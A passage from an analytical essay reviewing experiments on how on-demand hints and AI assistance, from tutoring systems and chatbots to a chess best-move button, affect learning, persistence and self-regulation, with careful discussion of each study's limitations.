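Students who asked for many hints learned significantly more with the button than with automatic hints, while those who asked for few learned about the same either way. Even students who often clicked through to the answer improved by 11 points with the button, whereas they got slightly worse with automatic hints. Razzaq and Heffernan say they don't know why, but they suggest that the frequent askers may have been good at judging when a hint would be useful and found the automatic ones distracting. The others may have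 included students who avoided help and so benefited when it came unasked.

This is good evidence that frequent requests are not always a bad sign, but weaker evidence for hint buttons in general. The experiment lasted one class period, and the students had been using the button all year, while the automatic hints were new and perhaps confusing. Nobody worked without hints, so the results can't show whether a button is better than no help. The automatic hints were also crude, because they appeared after every error, even a slip the student knew how to correct.

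Adding well-timed automatic help can work better than offering a help button alone. In *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma*, Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues (2020) studied university students learning to write logic proofs. All the students could click for a hint during practice. Some also got unrequested hints, only when a computer model predicted that their next step would be unproductive.

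The researchers built the model from earlier students' work on the same problems. They counted a step as productive if it led towards a short proof, even if the student took a long time. They also accepted a single quick guess that led nowhere, since guessing and checking can be a reasonable strategy, but took a run of such guesses as a sign that the student was lost. The unrequested hints gave only part of a step, because students in other experiments had learned to exploit automatic help to finish faster.

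On the final test, the students who received these extra hints wrote shorter proofs in less time than those who had only the button. An earlier version of the tutor, which gave frequent unrequested hints without trying to predict who needed them, improved test results only for students who started with little knowledge. Among students who started with more knowledge, those who used the most unrequested hints tended to do slightly worse, though this could have been chance.

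Letting students choose when to get a hint therefore worked better than giving them one after every error, but predicting when they needed help could work better still. Students who got predicted hints could also still press the button for one, so the result doesn't support removing that choice. The method would be hard to copy in code review. The predictions worked because many students had already solved the same problems, whereas the payments engineer is usually the first person to review a particular change.

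### Teaching people to ask

Another possibility is to leave the decision with students and teach them to decide better. Roll, Aleven and others built the Help Tutor to do this. It ran alongside the geometry tutor, compared students' actions with the rules for good help-seeking, and commented when students broke a rule. It might suggest that a student ask for a hint because the step looked difficult for her, or tell her to slow down.

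The researchers tried it in two classroom experiments, with 60 students in 2005 and 84 in 2006. In each, a comparison group used the ordinary geometry tutor. The second also included a lesson on seeking help, and exercises in which students predicted whether they could use a new theorem and then checked their predictions.

While students had the Help Tutor, they made fewer help-seeking errors and clicked through to the answer less often. After the second experiment, Roll and colleagues found that some of the improvement lasted when students went back to the ordinary tutor. In the following month, the trained students read a hint for an average of 12 seconds before asking for another, compared with 8 seconds in the comparison group. The trained students also gave better answers to questions about what a student should do in various situations, but they were no better at using optional hints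 on a paper test.

They didn't learn any more geometry, either. Both groups improved, and their scores were nearly the same in both experiments. In the first experiment, students whose logs showed more help-seeking errors learned less geometry (a correlation of −0.42), but the errors may not have caused much of this. If they had, reducing them should have raised geometry scores at least a little.

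One explanation Roll and colleagues consider is that students who don't care about geometry both ask for help badly and learn little, and getting them to read hints for longer wouldn't make them care. Another is that the Help Tutor could make students spend time on a hint but couldn't make them think about it. The improvement in help-seeking may also have been too small to affect learning, but then Roll and colleagues would have expected at least a slight trend in the scores.

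The students seem to have known more about how to ask for help well than they put into practice. In interviews, they often agreed with the Help Tutor's comments but disliked getting them. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* quotes the researchers' suggestion that students may prefer a correct answer now to an uncertain benefit later. If so, part of what they lack is self-control, which more instruction in when to ask won't give them.

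How students use help also depends heavily on the task. Koedinger and colleagues analysed a year of data on "gaming the system", or getting answers by exploiting the software, for example by requesting hints rapidly or guessing systematically. Differences between lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in how much students did this, while lasting differences between students accounted for at most 16%. In other studies, bored students were about twice as likely as others to start gaming within the next three minutes. Teachers might therefore reduce gaming more by rewriting tedious lessons than by correcting the students who do it.

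The Help Tutor dealt mainly with when students asked and how carefully they read. With a chatbot, students also have to decide what to ask. *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 undergraduates who were learning to build web pages with a chatbot's help. A question counted as specific if it identified both the knowledge the student needed and the kind of help the student wanted, such as an example or a hint. "What am I doing wrong" did not count because it doesn't name any piece of knowledge. At most about a quarter of the students' questions were specific, and students who thought they asked specific questions were no more likely to do so.

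HelpCoach is a chat window add-on that rates each question as the student writes it. If the question is vague, HelpCoach offers a template for revising it, with a choice of relevant concepts and kinds of help. If the question is specific, it does nothing. To test HelpCoach, Jin and colleagues briefly trained 40 other students to ask specific questions, then had them do two programming tasks with a chatbot. Half of them also had HelpCoach.

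In the second task, 65% of the questions HelpCoach users wrote were specific before the software prompted any changes, compared with 34% for the other group. Both groups also took a six-question test of programming knowledge before and after the tasks, and their immediate gains did not differ reliably. A week later, however, HelpCoach users still scored 1.9 questions above their initial scores, compared with 0.3 for the other group, a very large difference of 1.10 standard deviations.

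The estimate comes from the 30 students who came back, 17 from the HelpCoach group and 13 from the other. With so few, a few unusual scores could change it a lot, and the students who returned may have differed from those who didn't. The HelpCoach group also started with a slightly lower average (3.0 out of 6, compared with 3.5), so they had a little more room to improve. The result is promising, but a larger experiment could easily show a much smaller effect.

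It is also unclear whether the students learned to ask better questions. In the session a week later, they did a third task without HelpCoach, and 44% of their questions were specific, compared with 32% for the other group. With so few students, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The groups' ratings of their own self-regulation didn't differ.

HelpCoach may have improved students' memory more directly. To revise a vague question, a student had to work out which programming concept her problem involved, often by choosing from a short list of likely ones. This was a small programming exercise, much like naming the rule behind each step in geometry. Following the Help Tutor's advice to slow down or ask for a hint didn't require any geometry, which could be why it changed students' habits without improving their scores.

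Jin and colleagues also had to improve the chatbot's answers. When students in the first study asked for one kind of help, the chatbot added other kinds about two-thirds of the time, so a student who asked only for a hint could easily get the solution as well. For the experiment with HelpCoach, the researchers told the chatbot what kind of help the student was asking for in each question. It then gave only that kind about 60% of the time.

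## How AI help on demand affects the skill being practised

Students who ask for a lot of help often learn less, but it takes an experiment to show whether the help is the cause. One such experiment ran for twelve weeks in chess clubs.

### Twelve weeks with a best-move button

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani published the chess experiment in October 2025 as *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 players had all trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They practised at home alongside their usual coaching and received $10 plus bonuses of up to $150. Using chess also let the researchers keep the AI the same for twelve weeks, whereas companies keep changing the models behind their chatbots.

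Each student played training games on an app against a computer opponent set to their level. Everyone got automatic alerts, which marked a position as important without giving the move. After the student moved, the app either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed it and explained why it mattered. One group also had a button that gave the best move before they moved, and *AI-Enabled Chess Training* shows that it came with the idea behind the move and a suggested continuation.

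Suppose a student's knight could jump to a square where it would attack the king and queen at once, but a bishop guards that square. She knows from the alert that there is something to find. She might notice the knight move, reject it because of the bishop, look elsewhere, then come back and see that she can first give up her rook to remove the bishop. If she never sees this, she gets the answer afterwards and can compare it with what she was thinking. If she presses the button, she plays the same move, but she hasn't searched for it and has no idea of her own to compare it with.

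After twelve weeks, students without the button had improved by 64% and students with it by 30%. This difference was hard to see in their training games. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis writes that students with the button did significantly better during training, but that the others had closed the gap by the end, even though they couldn't look up the best move.

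Students pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the twelfth week. By then they were requesting help every three or four moves, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They also played 24% fewer training games than the other group, and many said that using the button made training less rewarding.

Playing less probably explains only part of the difference in learning. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, 24% fewer games would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. That would account for 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The rest would have to come from what students did during their games.

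Poulidis and his colleagues think that the button replaced productive struggle. Requests did harm on positions that were hard but within the student's reach, and made little difference on positions that were easy or far too hard for her. This is plausible, because a student learns little from finding an obvious move and would probably have failed to find one far beyond her. But students chose which positions to ask about, so this breakdown is less reliable than the comparison between the two groups.

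The researchers call the positions that were hard but within reach the "zone of proximal development", a term from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Glessmer would have preferred another name, partly because Vygotsky was writing about what a learner can do with guidance from a teacher or a more capable peer. The choice of definition changes the explanation of what went wrong. If a student could have found the move alone, revealing it was overhelp. If she could have found it only with a hint, she needed help, but the button gave her the whole answer when part of it would have been enough.

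Stronger players fared no better than weaker ones. Motivation gave some protection, since the button reduced learning substantially less for students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, though even they learned less with it than without it. Knowledge at Wharton says these students enjoyed chess, but some may have put in the hours because a coach or parent pushed them, so weekly hours measure enjoyment only indirectly.

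The gap remained when the researchers tested the students again some weeks after training ended. This matters because someone who loses a familiar button may need a few games to adjust, which could look like a lack of skill in a test on the last day. The researchers also asked button users what training they would choose in future, and the most popular answer, from 40% of them, was no tips at all.

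### Too much control or too many answers

The button, which Poulidis calls a subtle difference in design, changed what help students could get as well as who decided when it came. Students without the button never saw the best move before choosing their own, while students with it could see the best move on every turn. The button users learned less, but this could be because they chose when to get help, because the help consisted of solutions, or because of the combination.

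A third group, with no button, could have separated these explanations. The app would have shown them the best move unasked, about as often as the button users requested it. If they had learned as little as the button users, the problem would be seeing the solutions, and if they had learned more, it would be letting students choose when to see them.

The distinction matters for code review. A company worried about the payments engineer's button could remove it and automatically attach the second AI's verdict to every pull request. This help would be system-regulated, but it would give her more answers than before.

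The experiment also doesn't show whether the button was worse than having no AI at all. Poulidis and his colleagues compared the students with club players who hadn't taken part, and found that both groups on the app had improved more. But they didn't choose at random who stayed off the app. The players who did may have been less keen or had less time for chess, and so might have improved less anyway. The app also gave its users extra games and feedback, which could have helped the button users even if the button itself harmed their learning.

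An AI's answer may be unusually hard to resist in chess. The app's leaderboard ranked students partly on performance, and the button gave them a move they could trust. Glessmer suggests that an AI might do less harm if it offered points to consider, as a friend would, because the learner would still have to judge whether those points were right.

### A chatbot that gave answers and one that gave hints

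An earlier experiment comes closer to separating control from answers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and others, 2024), nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics and then took an exam without help. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time and would solve a problem if asked. Others used GPT Tutor, which was the same model with instructions to give hints designed by teachers. A third group had no AI.

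In practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the group with no AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, however, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the no-AI group. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the GPT Tutor students did about as well as the no-AI group, and that Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, was surprised to find any harm.

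Students could ask either chatbot for help when they wanted it, so on-demand help doesn't always reduce learning. The difference seems to have come from the help each chatbot gave. But GPT Tutor's users scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice and no higher in the exam, so their better practice scores reflected the help they were getting rather than extra learning.

The 17% loss was also smaller than it may sound, at about 0.19 standard deviations, because exam marks varied widely from student to student. Students took the exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the result doesn't show whether they would have caught up by the following week.

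### Asking often and asking seldom

The chatbot experiment in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared giving people answers with giving them hints. In each puzzle, the participants, 132 American adults with university degrees, used a set of clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again for about eight minutes.

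People with access to AI help could ask for it once per puzzle. A solved puzzle earned one point, or 0.8 if the person had asked for help. The help showed one group the correct place of one of the six objects, and showed another group the correct places of three. It came from a simulated AI that never made a mistake. The researchers measured skill by the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute. Most people improved with practice, and the median skill score rose from 1.89 in the first phase to 3.35 in the last.

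Wu and colleagues first compared people by how often they had asked for help. They classed the 24 people who had asked on more than 40% of the puzzles as heavy users, and paired each with someone who had never asked but had done similarly well in the first phase. In the last phase, the heavy users placed an average of 4.15 objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their partners placed 4.99 correctly in 78 seconds. The 36 light users were about as fast as their partners and perhaps slightly more accurate.

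This doesn't establish that light use is safe and heavy use is harmful, because nobody assigned people to be heavy users. The pairing made people alike in their first eight minutes, but they may still have differed in how quickly they learned afterwards. Someone who still hadn't found a good strategy halfway through the experiment would have more reason to ask for help, and would probably have done badly at the end even if the help had no effect. The comparison group may also have been unusual. Of the 72 people who never asked for help, 30 had access to it and chose not to use it, which may mean they were more persistent or more confident than most.

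The comparison between the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and gives a less alarming result. People who could reveal three objects finished with about the same skill as people who had no AI. Those who could reveal only one finished with somewhat less skill, though a difference that large would arise by chance about eight times in 100.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the single-object help did more harm, despite offering less, because it interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier, and sometimes it only repeated a clue they already had. People in that group spent 85% of their time working alone before any request, but only 65% on the puzzles where they asked for help. They rated the help as less useful than the three-object group did, yet still requested it on 22% of puzzles.

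Stronger and weaker solvers in the three-object group had different results, which the group average doesn't show. Wu and colleagues split people by their first-phase scores. In the last phase, the stronger half of this group placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute and the weaker half 2.63. Without AI, the corresponding scores were 4.82 and 3.36. So the stronger solvers may have gained from access to help while the weaker ones lost. The weaker solvers also asked for help on more of the puzzles (37%, compared with 22%) and did less work on their own before asking.

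The weaker solvers in the three-object group nevertheless agreed more strongly that they had found a strategy, with an average rating of 4.37 compared with 4.04 for the stronger solvers. In the group without AI, the two halves rated themselves about equally. Getting puzzles right with help may therefore have made weaker solvers think they knew how to solve them. However, each half contained only about 20 people, and the researchers tested the gap between stronger and weaker solvers within each group but did not test whether AI had widened it.

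In the chess experiment, by contrast, both strong and weak players improved less with the button than without it. This may be because the chess app matched the opponent to each student's level, so everyone faced positions that were hard for them. In the puzzle experiment, weak and strong solvers faced the same puzzles, so the weak ones had more reason to ask for help.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a follow-up with the same kind of puzzle, tested more directly whether asking for help causes the loss. Participants with access to AI were randomly assigned a lower or higher cost per request. Those with the lower cost made about twice as many requests (an average of 6.7, compared with 3.3) and improved by 1.32 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with the higher cost and 1.95 for those with no AI.

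This order is what we would expect if asking for help reduced learning, but the evidence for it is weak. With 124 people, even the difference between the first and last of these groups passed only a lenient statistical test. The clearest result was that the people who had paid less for help were slower in the final phase than those who had never had it, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92. They were also no more accurate.

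The researchers also found that people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of requests no longer predicted improvement. Two people who ask equally often may therefore learn different amounts, depending on whether they ask at once or after several minutes of trying. However, the researchers didn't assign anyone to try for longer, so part of this may again reflect existing differences between participants.

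### When access to a chatbot helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that access to an ordinary chatbot can improve what students know without it. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI and didn't restrict how they used it. About two-thirds of the students with access used it.

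Everyone then took a short multiple-choice test without AI. Students who had been free to use it earlier got 63% of the questions right, compared with 56% for the others. On a longer test a week later, they still scored five percentage points higher. Both differences were 0.27 standard deviations. The students also wrote a second essay without AI. Those who had been allowed AI the week before wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question, though graders' overall ratings of the two groups didn't differ reliably.

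Some of the seven-point gain may not reflect learning. Students who had been allowed AI broke the rules more often during the first test, perhaps because they had just been using a chatbot and kept using it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking explains at most about a third of the gain.

A more important limitation is that the experiment held study time roughly constant. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, since there was little else to do in the room. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching for information. At home, they might have spent the time saved on something else, and Contractor and Reyes avoid concluding that widespread AI use would raise learning.

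The Middlebury students also differed from the chess players in what they were learning. The test measured their knowledge of a topic, and they most often used AI to explain a concept. A student who asks how gene editing works still has to understand and remember the explanation, whereas a chess player who presses the button skips the search for a move, which she'll later have to do alone. Code review requires both knowledge and search. The payments engineer might learn a good deal by asking an AI how banks recognise a repeated request, but lose practice by asking it whether a particular change contains a fault.

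How students used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the users by their conversations. About half had worked with the AI, mainly by asking for explanations, and about a third had made it do the work for them. The students who had made it do the work wrote better essays while they had AI, by 0.54 standard deviations, but this advantage had disappeared a week later, when they wrote without it. Their gain on the knowledge test had shrunk to 0.19 standard deviations, which could have been chance, while the students who had mainly asked for explanations were still ahead by 0.29.

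These two groups chose how they worked, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between heavy and light users. The difference between 0.19 and 0.29 is also small for groups of this size. The essays are more convincing evidence, because a large improvement that disappears when the AI is removed is hard to interpret as learning.

Other experiments have also had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes combined estimates from 13 of them and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations on measures of learning, with losses mostly where AI could do the practice in the learner's place. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) describes two studies by one researcher. One produced tentative evidence that a little AI-supported practice helped struggling middle-school students with mathematics. In the other, an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and lowered their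 grades.

### Thirty months of homework and exams

Students at home can stop when their homework is finished, and a chatbot can finish it quickly. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary-school students in a county in central China as they took up AI tools of their own choice. In a June 2025 survey, about 80% said they used AI and gave the month they had started. The researchers had up to 30 months of each student's exam results and homework scores, and the time between opening each assignment and handing it in.

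Students chose when to start using AI, so the researchers compared changes in users' and non-users' scores rather than simply comparing the two groups. If a student's exam average fell from 100 to 82 after she started using AI, and the average of students who never used it rose from 100 to 102 over the same months, the estimated effect would be −18 − 2, or −20 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is at least reasonable here, because the groups' scores were almost identical and moved together until the users started.

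Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their scores in monthly exams, which they took without AI, had fallen by 20%. Exam scores fell by about 5% among students who used AI for less than an hour a week and by about 30% among those who used it for at least five hours.

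Entrance exam scores also fell among students who had used AI for at least two years, by 24% for high school and 18% for college. Scores fell less among newer users. The Decoder's headline, *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*, is therefore true only of the entrance exams, because monthly scores had fallen by their full amount within six months.

Despite the delay, the harm itself may take less than two years to develop. A monthly exam covers recent lessons, while an entrance exam covers several years of them. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of the material for that summer's entrance exam. Short experiments can therefore miss losses that build up as a person relies on AI for more of what she is supposed to learn. But in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and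 colleagues (2026) found some effects after about ten minutes.

The entrance-exam figures are less reliable than the monthly ones. Each student takes these exams only once, so the researchers couldn't check that users' and non-users' scores had been following the same trend before the users took up AI. Also, anyone with two years of use by June 2025 had started by mid-2023, when few students in the county used AI, and these early users may differ from students who started later.

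The size of the monthly loss also calls for some caution. In percentage terms, it is similar to the 17% that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey, but the Chinese students lost 0.84 standard deviations in mathematics, more than four times the loss in the Turkish experiment. Students in China used AI for months rather than one session, which may explain much of the difference. But people who start using AI may also be losing interest in school, and the estimated effect of AI would include any decline this caused.

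Strömberg and colleagues reasonably reply that if loss of interest often caused falls this large, some students who didn't use AI should have had them too, but they found only five who did. A subtler problem is that the time saved on homework was only 5% or 6% of a student's weekly study time, which seems too little to lower exam scores by 20%. The researchers suggest that students who hand over their weekend homework to AI also hand over other work, and that missing the practice makes later lessons harder to follow.

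Most of the loss occurred among students who seem to have had AI do their homework. Of those who had used it for more than five months, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest non-users. They got high homework scores but low exam scores. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users also did about as well as them in exams, and they hadn't been better students to begin with. But they may have had stricter parents or known better how to study with AI, so making everyone spend longer on homework might not have the same effect.

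The estimated loss after five months of use also shrank, from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. It shrank even among the earliest users, so differences between earlier and later users don't explain the change. Students or teachers may have learned to limit the loss.

### What separates harmful use from harmless use

How often a person asks for help doesn't reliably predict, on its own, how much learning they lose. In the chess experiment, requests did little harm on positions that were too easy or too hard, and in the second puzzle experiment the number of requests didn't predict learning once the researchers accounted for how long people had worked alone. A person's skill isn't a reliable predictor either. Weaker solvers seemed to lose most in the first puzzle experiment, but in China the loss was 24% for the top third of students and 16% for the bottom third. In the chess experiment,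 the help button reduced learning for players of all levels.

A more informative question is whether the AI did the step that the person later had to do alone. The chess button found the move, and GPT Base could solve the problem. Students who had AI write their essays lost their advantage when they had to write without it. The same seems to have happened with homework in China, and Contractor and Reyes mention a similar result for software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. In contrast, GPT Tutor left students to work out the solution, and students at Middlebury who asked for explanations still had to answer the test questions themselves.

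The people who could reveal three of six objects still got plenty of practice at the step the researchers tested. That may explain why their average skill didn't suffer, even though the AI did half of the answer whenever they used it. They could ask only once per puzzle, paid for it, and had to place the other three objects by reasoning from the clues. They also didn't use AI at all on most puzzles.

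People can also learn from a finished answer without struggling to produce it, as they do from worked examples. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, studied people learning to write cover letters. In one of their experiments, people who only read a letter written by AI later wrote as well as people who had practised with the AI tool. Cover letters may be especially easy to learn this way, because much of the skill lies in knowing what a good one looks like, and a reader can see this on the page. But a best move in a game or a verdict on a pull request doesn't show the false leads that a player or reviewer would have had to rule out.

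Learners can also do the step themselves after getting help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee who practised fractions for one lesson, some of them with an AI tutor. After a mistake, half of the students had to get three questions in a row right on the same skill before moving on. FutureEd reports that, a week later, students who had both this rule and an AI tutor that took them through their mistakes had learned slightly more. The students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, so the extra learning didn't come from more practice.

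The difficulty of that practice matters too. A researcher from the chess experiment also worked on a chatbot for a Python programming course, described in a Knowledge at Wharton interview. The researchers used AI to choose problems that matched each student's level, so that students would struggle productively more of the time. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam than those who worked through a fixed sequence with the same tutor. The gain is modest, but it supports the explanation that Poulidis and his colleagues gave for the chess result, which is that the help button reduced learning by taking away work on problems of the right difficulty.

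## How AI help on demand affects self-regulation

By the end of the chess experiment, players with the best-move button were pressing it about twice as often as at the start. They may have been giving in to temptation more and more, or they may have changed in a way that would persist without the button. People who write about AI often fail to distinguish these possibilities. For example, *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) states that heavy or unreflective AI use "erodes" self-monitoring. That word suggests lasting damage, but the review is partly describing people who accept quick, fluent answers without checking them, and who might check carefully if they had no answer in front of them.

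There are at least three separate claims here:

1. **Temptation:** while help is available, people use it when they would have done better to resist.
2. **Persistence:** once people have had help, they give up sooner without it.
3. **Capacity:** long use of on-demand help leaves people less able to regulate themselves, even on new tasks.

Suppose the payments engineer has started pressing the button before she reads the code. If temptation is the only problem, she will read carefully again as soon as the company removes the button. If her persistence has suffered, she will still give up too early on difficult changes for a while after that. If her capacity for self-regulation has declined, she will also manage her effort badly on work that never involved the button.

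Claims about temptation, persistence and the capacity for self-regulation each need their own evidence. Frequent use of help may be sensible, so to establish temptation, researchers have to show that people use help against their own plans or interests. To test persistence, they have to give help to a randomly chosen group, take it away, and measure how often people give up separately from how often they make mistakes. To test capacity, they have to wait some weeks and then see how people plan, monitor themselves and seek help on an unfamiliar task.

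### The cost of resisting

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) drops the usual assumption in economic theory that ignoring an option takes no effort. Under that assumption, an extra option can't hurt anyone, because a person who would be worse off using it can ignore it.

In the model, a junior researcher chooses between a quick project and a long one in each period. A successful quick project gives a payoff of 1 immediately, while a successful long project gives a larger payoff in the next period. A beginner succeeds more often with AI, but she becomes an expert only by working alone. An expert always succeeds alone, so she has no use for AI.

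The long project pays nothing at once, so choosing it takes self-control, which costs her

α × (T − r)²

T is the largest immediate payoff she could expect, r is the immediate payoff from what she chooses, and α measures how hard she finds it to resist temptation. Because the gap between T and r is squared, doubling it quadruples the cost.

An example with invented numbers shows how an AI button can do harm even when it isn't used. Suppose that a beginner succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, that success at a long project is worth 3 after allowing for the wait, and that α is 1. Without AI, she could expect 0.4 from a quick project, and turning it down takes away 0.4², or 0.16. The long project is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.16, or 1.04. After that project she is an expert. A quick project would now give her 1 for certain, and turning it down takes away 1, so each long project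 is worth 3 − 1, or 2.

Once the beginner has an AI button, she could expect 0.8 from a quick project with AI, and turning that down subtracts 0.64 from the value of a long one. Doing the long project alone is then worth only 0.56 to her. Having the AI do it is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.64, or 1.76, but she remains a beginner and gets 1.76 every time. The last column below weights the first period at 10% and all later periods together at 90%, as a fairly patient person might.

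| Situation | First period | Each later period | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No button | 1.04 | 2.00 | 1.904 |
| Button, never pressed | 0.56 | 2.00 | 1.856 |
| Button, AI does the long projects | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.760 |

Not pressing the button is worth 1.856 to her and pressing it is worth 1.760, so she is right not to press it, but she would have been better off if the button hadn't been there. The average loss is small because it lasts only until she becomes an expert. If resisting took her no effort, she would get 2.82 with or without the button.

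A less patient researcher, who gives later periods only 80% of the weight, uses the AI because that is worth 1.76 to her and working alone is worth 1.71. Temptation causes this choice. Without any cost of self-control, she would prefer to work alone, by 2.64 to 2.40. With the AI, she still does the long project but no longer learns from it, which Fudenberg and Levine call "blowing off".

The button can also change which project a beginner chooses, even if she never presses it. If α is 3 and the other numbers are as in the table, she chooses the long project when AI is unavailable. When AI is available, turning down the quick payoff becomes so hard that she settles for the quick project and does it without AI. This result depends on the difficulty of resisting rising more and more steeply with temptation, but the loss in the table would occur even if the difficulty rose at a constant rate.

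Fudenberg and Levine also get the opposite result, in which AI increases the skill people acquire. An expert in this model faces more temptation than a beginner, because her quick projects always succeed, so someone with poor self-control may prefer to stay a beginner. Suppose a beginner succeeds half the time alone and 90% of the time with AI, a long project is worth 4, and α is 3.5. Without AI, she gets 0.5 × 4 − 3.5 × 0.5², or 1.125, from each long project. She would get only 1 as an expert, so she stays a beginner. Once AI is available, the most she can get as a beginner who relies on it is 0.9, so if she is patient enough, she works alone for one period and becomes an expert. She ends up with more skill but is worse off than she was before AI.

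The model shows only that an unpressed button could do harm, and nobody knows what value of α would describe a real person. It also assumes that experts do better without AI. If the second AI is better than the engineer at finding faults in payment code, the temptation won't end when she becomes an expert. And because α never changes, AI in this model makes resisting take more effort without making anyone less able to resist. The extra effort disappears as soon as someone takes the button away. So even if Fudenberg and Levine are right about temptation, their model doesn't support the claim about capacity.

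### Using AI more than people say they want to

If resisting the help button is hard, people should sometimes prefer not to have it, and many of the chess players said they would choose to train without tips. Another sign that resisting is hard would be a gap between how people want to work and what they do when help is available.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such a gap on small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or thanking a birthday guest. They asked one group of Americans whether they would rather do each task alone or with AI, and had another group do the tasks with a chatbot just below the answer box. The first group chose AI for 33% of the tasks, but the second used it on 47%. On the easiest versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. People who used AI finished no faster.

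People also overestimated how much time AI would save them. In another study by Yu and colleagues, participants expected it to save 56 seconds a task, but it saved about eight, and on the easiest tasks it made them slower. This overestimate helps explain why people used the chatbot at all, but it explains less of the gap between preference and behaviour. People who only imagined doing the tasks also expected large savings, and they still mostly preferred to work alone.

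The gap is therefore some evidence of temptation, but not strong evidence. The two groups contained different people, and the researchers counted anyone who typed a single prompt as having used AI, even if they were curious or checking an answer they already had. Participants also had very little at stake, and someone who asks a chatbot to add two numbers may have no trouble resisting AI help when she cares about the work.

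In a third study, the researchers made some people use AI for two tasks and others work alone, then let them all choose whether to use AI. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. People who had done no tasks beforehand used it about as often as those who had worked alone, so the difference came from using AI rather than from working alone. But people made the choice immediately afterwards, and may just have carried on as they had begun.

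People might also overuse AI help because they don't notice how much of the work they are handing over. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had adults practise fractions with an AI assistant that gave a full answer only if they asked for one. After each problem, some of them read a short note on how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer.

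The notes reduced requests for full answers and improved scores on a later test without AI, but both results barely passed a lenient statistical test. People who had just asked for a full answer did so again on the next problem 56% of the time with the notes and 70% without them. The points had no clear effect on either outcome, although people who could lose points used the assistant less overall. The effect of the notes suggests that some people hadn't fully understood what they were doing, since the notes should have made little difference to people who understood and just couldn't resist. But a note after every problem may also work as mild disapproval. The points were worth no money, so their lack of a clear effect doesn't show that incentives don't matter.

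### Giving up once the AI has gone

Liu and colleagues tested persistence in three randomised trials with 1,222 people, recruited online and paid a fixed amount. In the first trial, people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so people in this group could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed it, and everyone did the last three alone. People could skip any problem, and they knew that neither skipping nor a wrong answer would affect their pay.

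On those last three problems, people who had been given the AI earlier solved 57% and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 73% and skipped 11%.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the researchers' exclusions removed more of the weakest participants from the group that worked alone than from the group with AI. To limit the analysis to people who could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, as well as anyone who failed an attention check. But people who couldn't do fractions could still solve three problems with the AI's help. The exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 who had AI.

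By a rough calculation, about 42 more people would have left the AI group if it had lost people at the same rate. In the extreme case that those 42 solved none of the last three problems, the rest of the group must have solved about 74%, and no gap would remain. The true distortion is probably smaller, but nobody can tell from this trial how much smaller.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in a second trial with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, about 12% and 13%. People who had been given AI help solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. This difference of 0.19 standard deviations was less than half the size of the difference in the first trial. The AI group also skipped 10% of the problems, compared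 with 7% for the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

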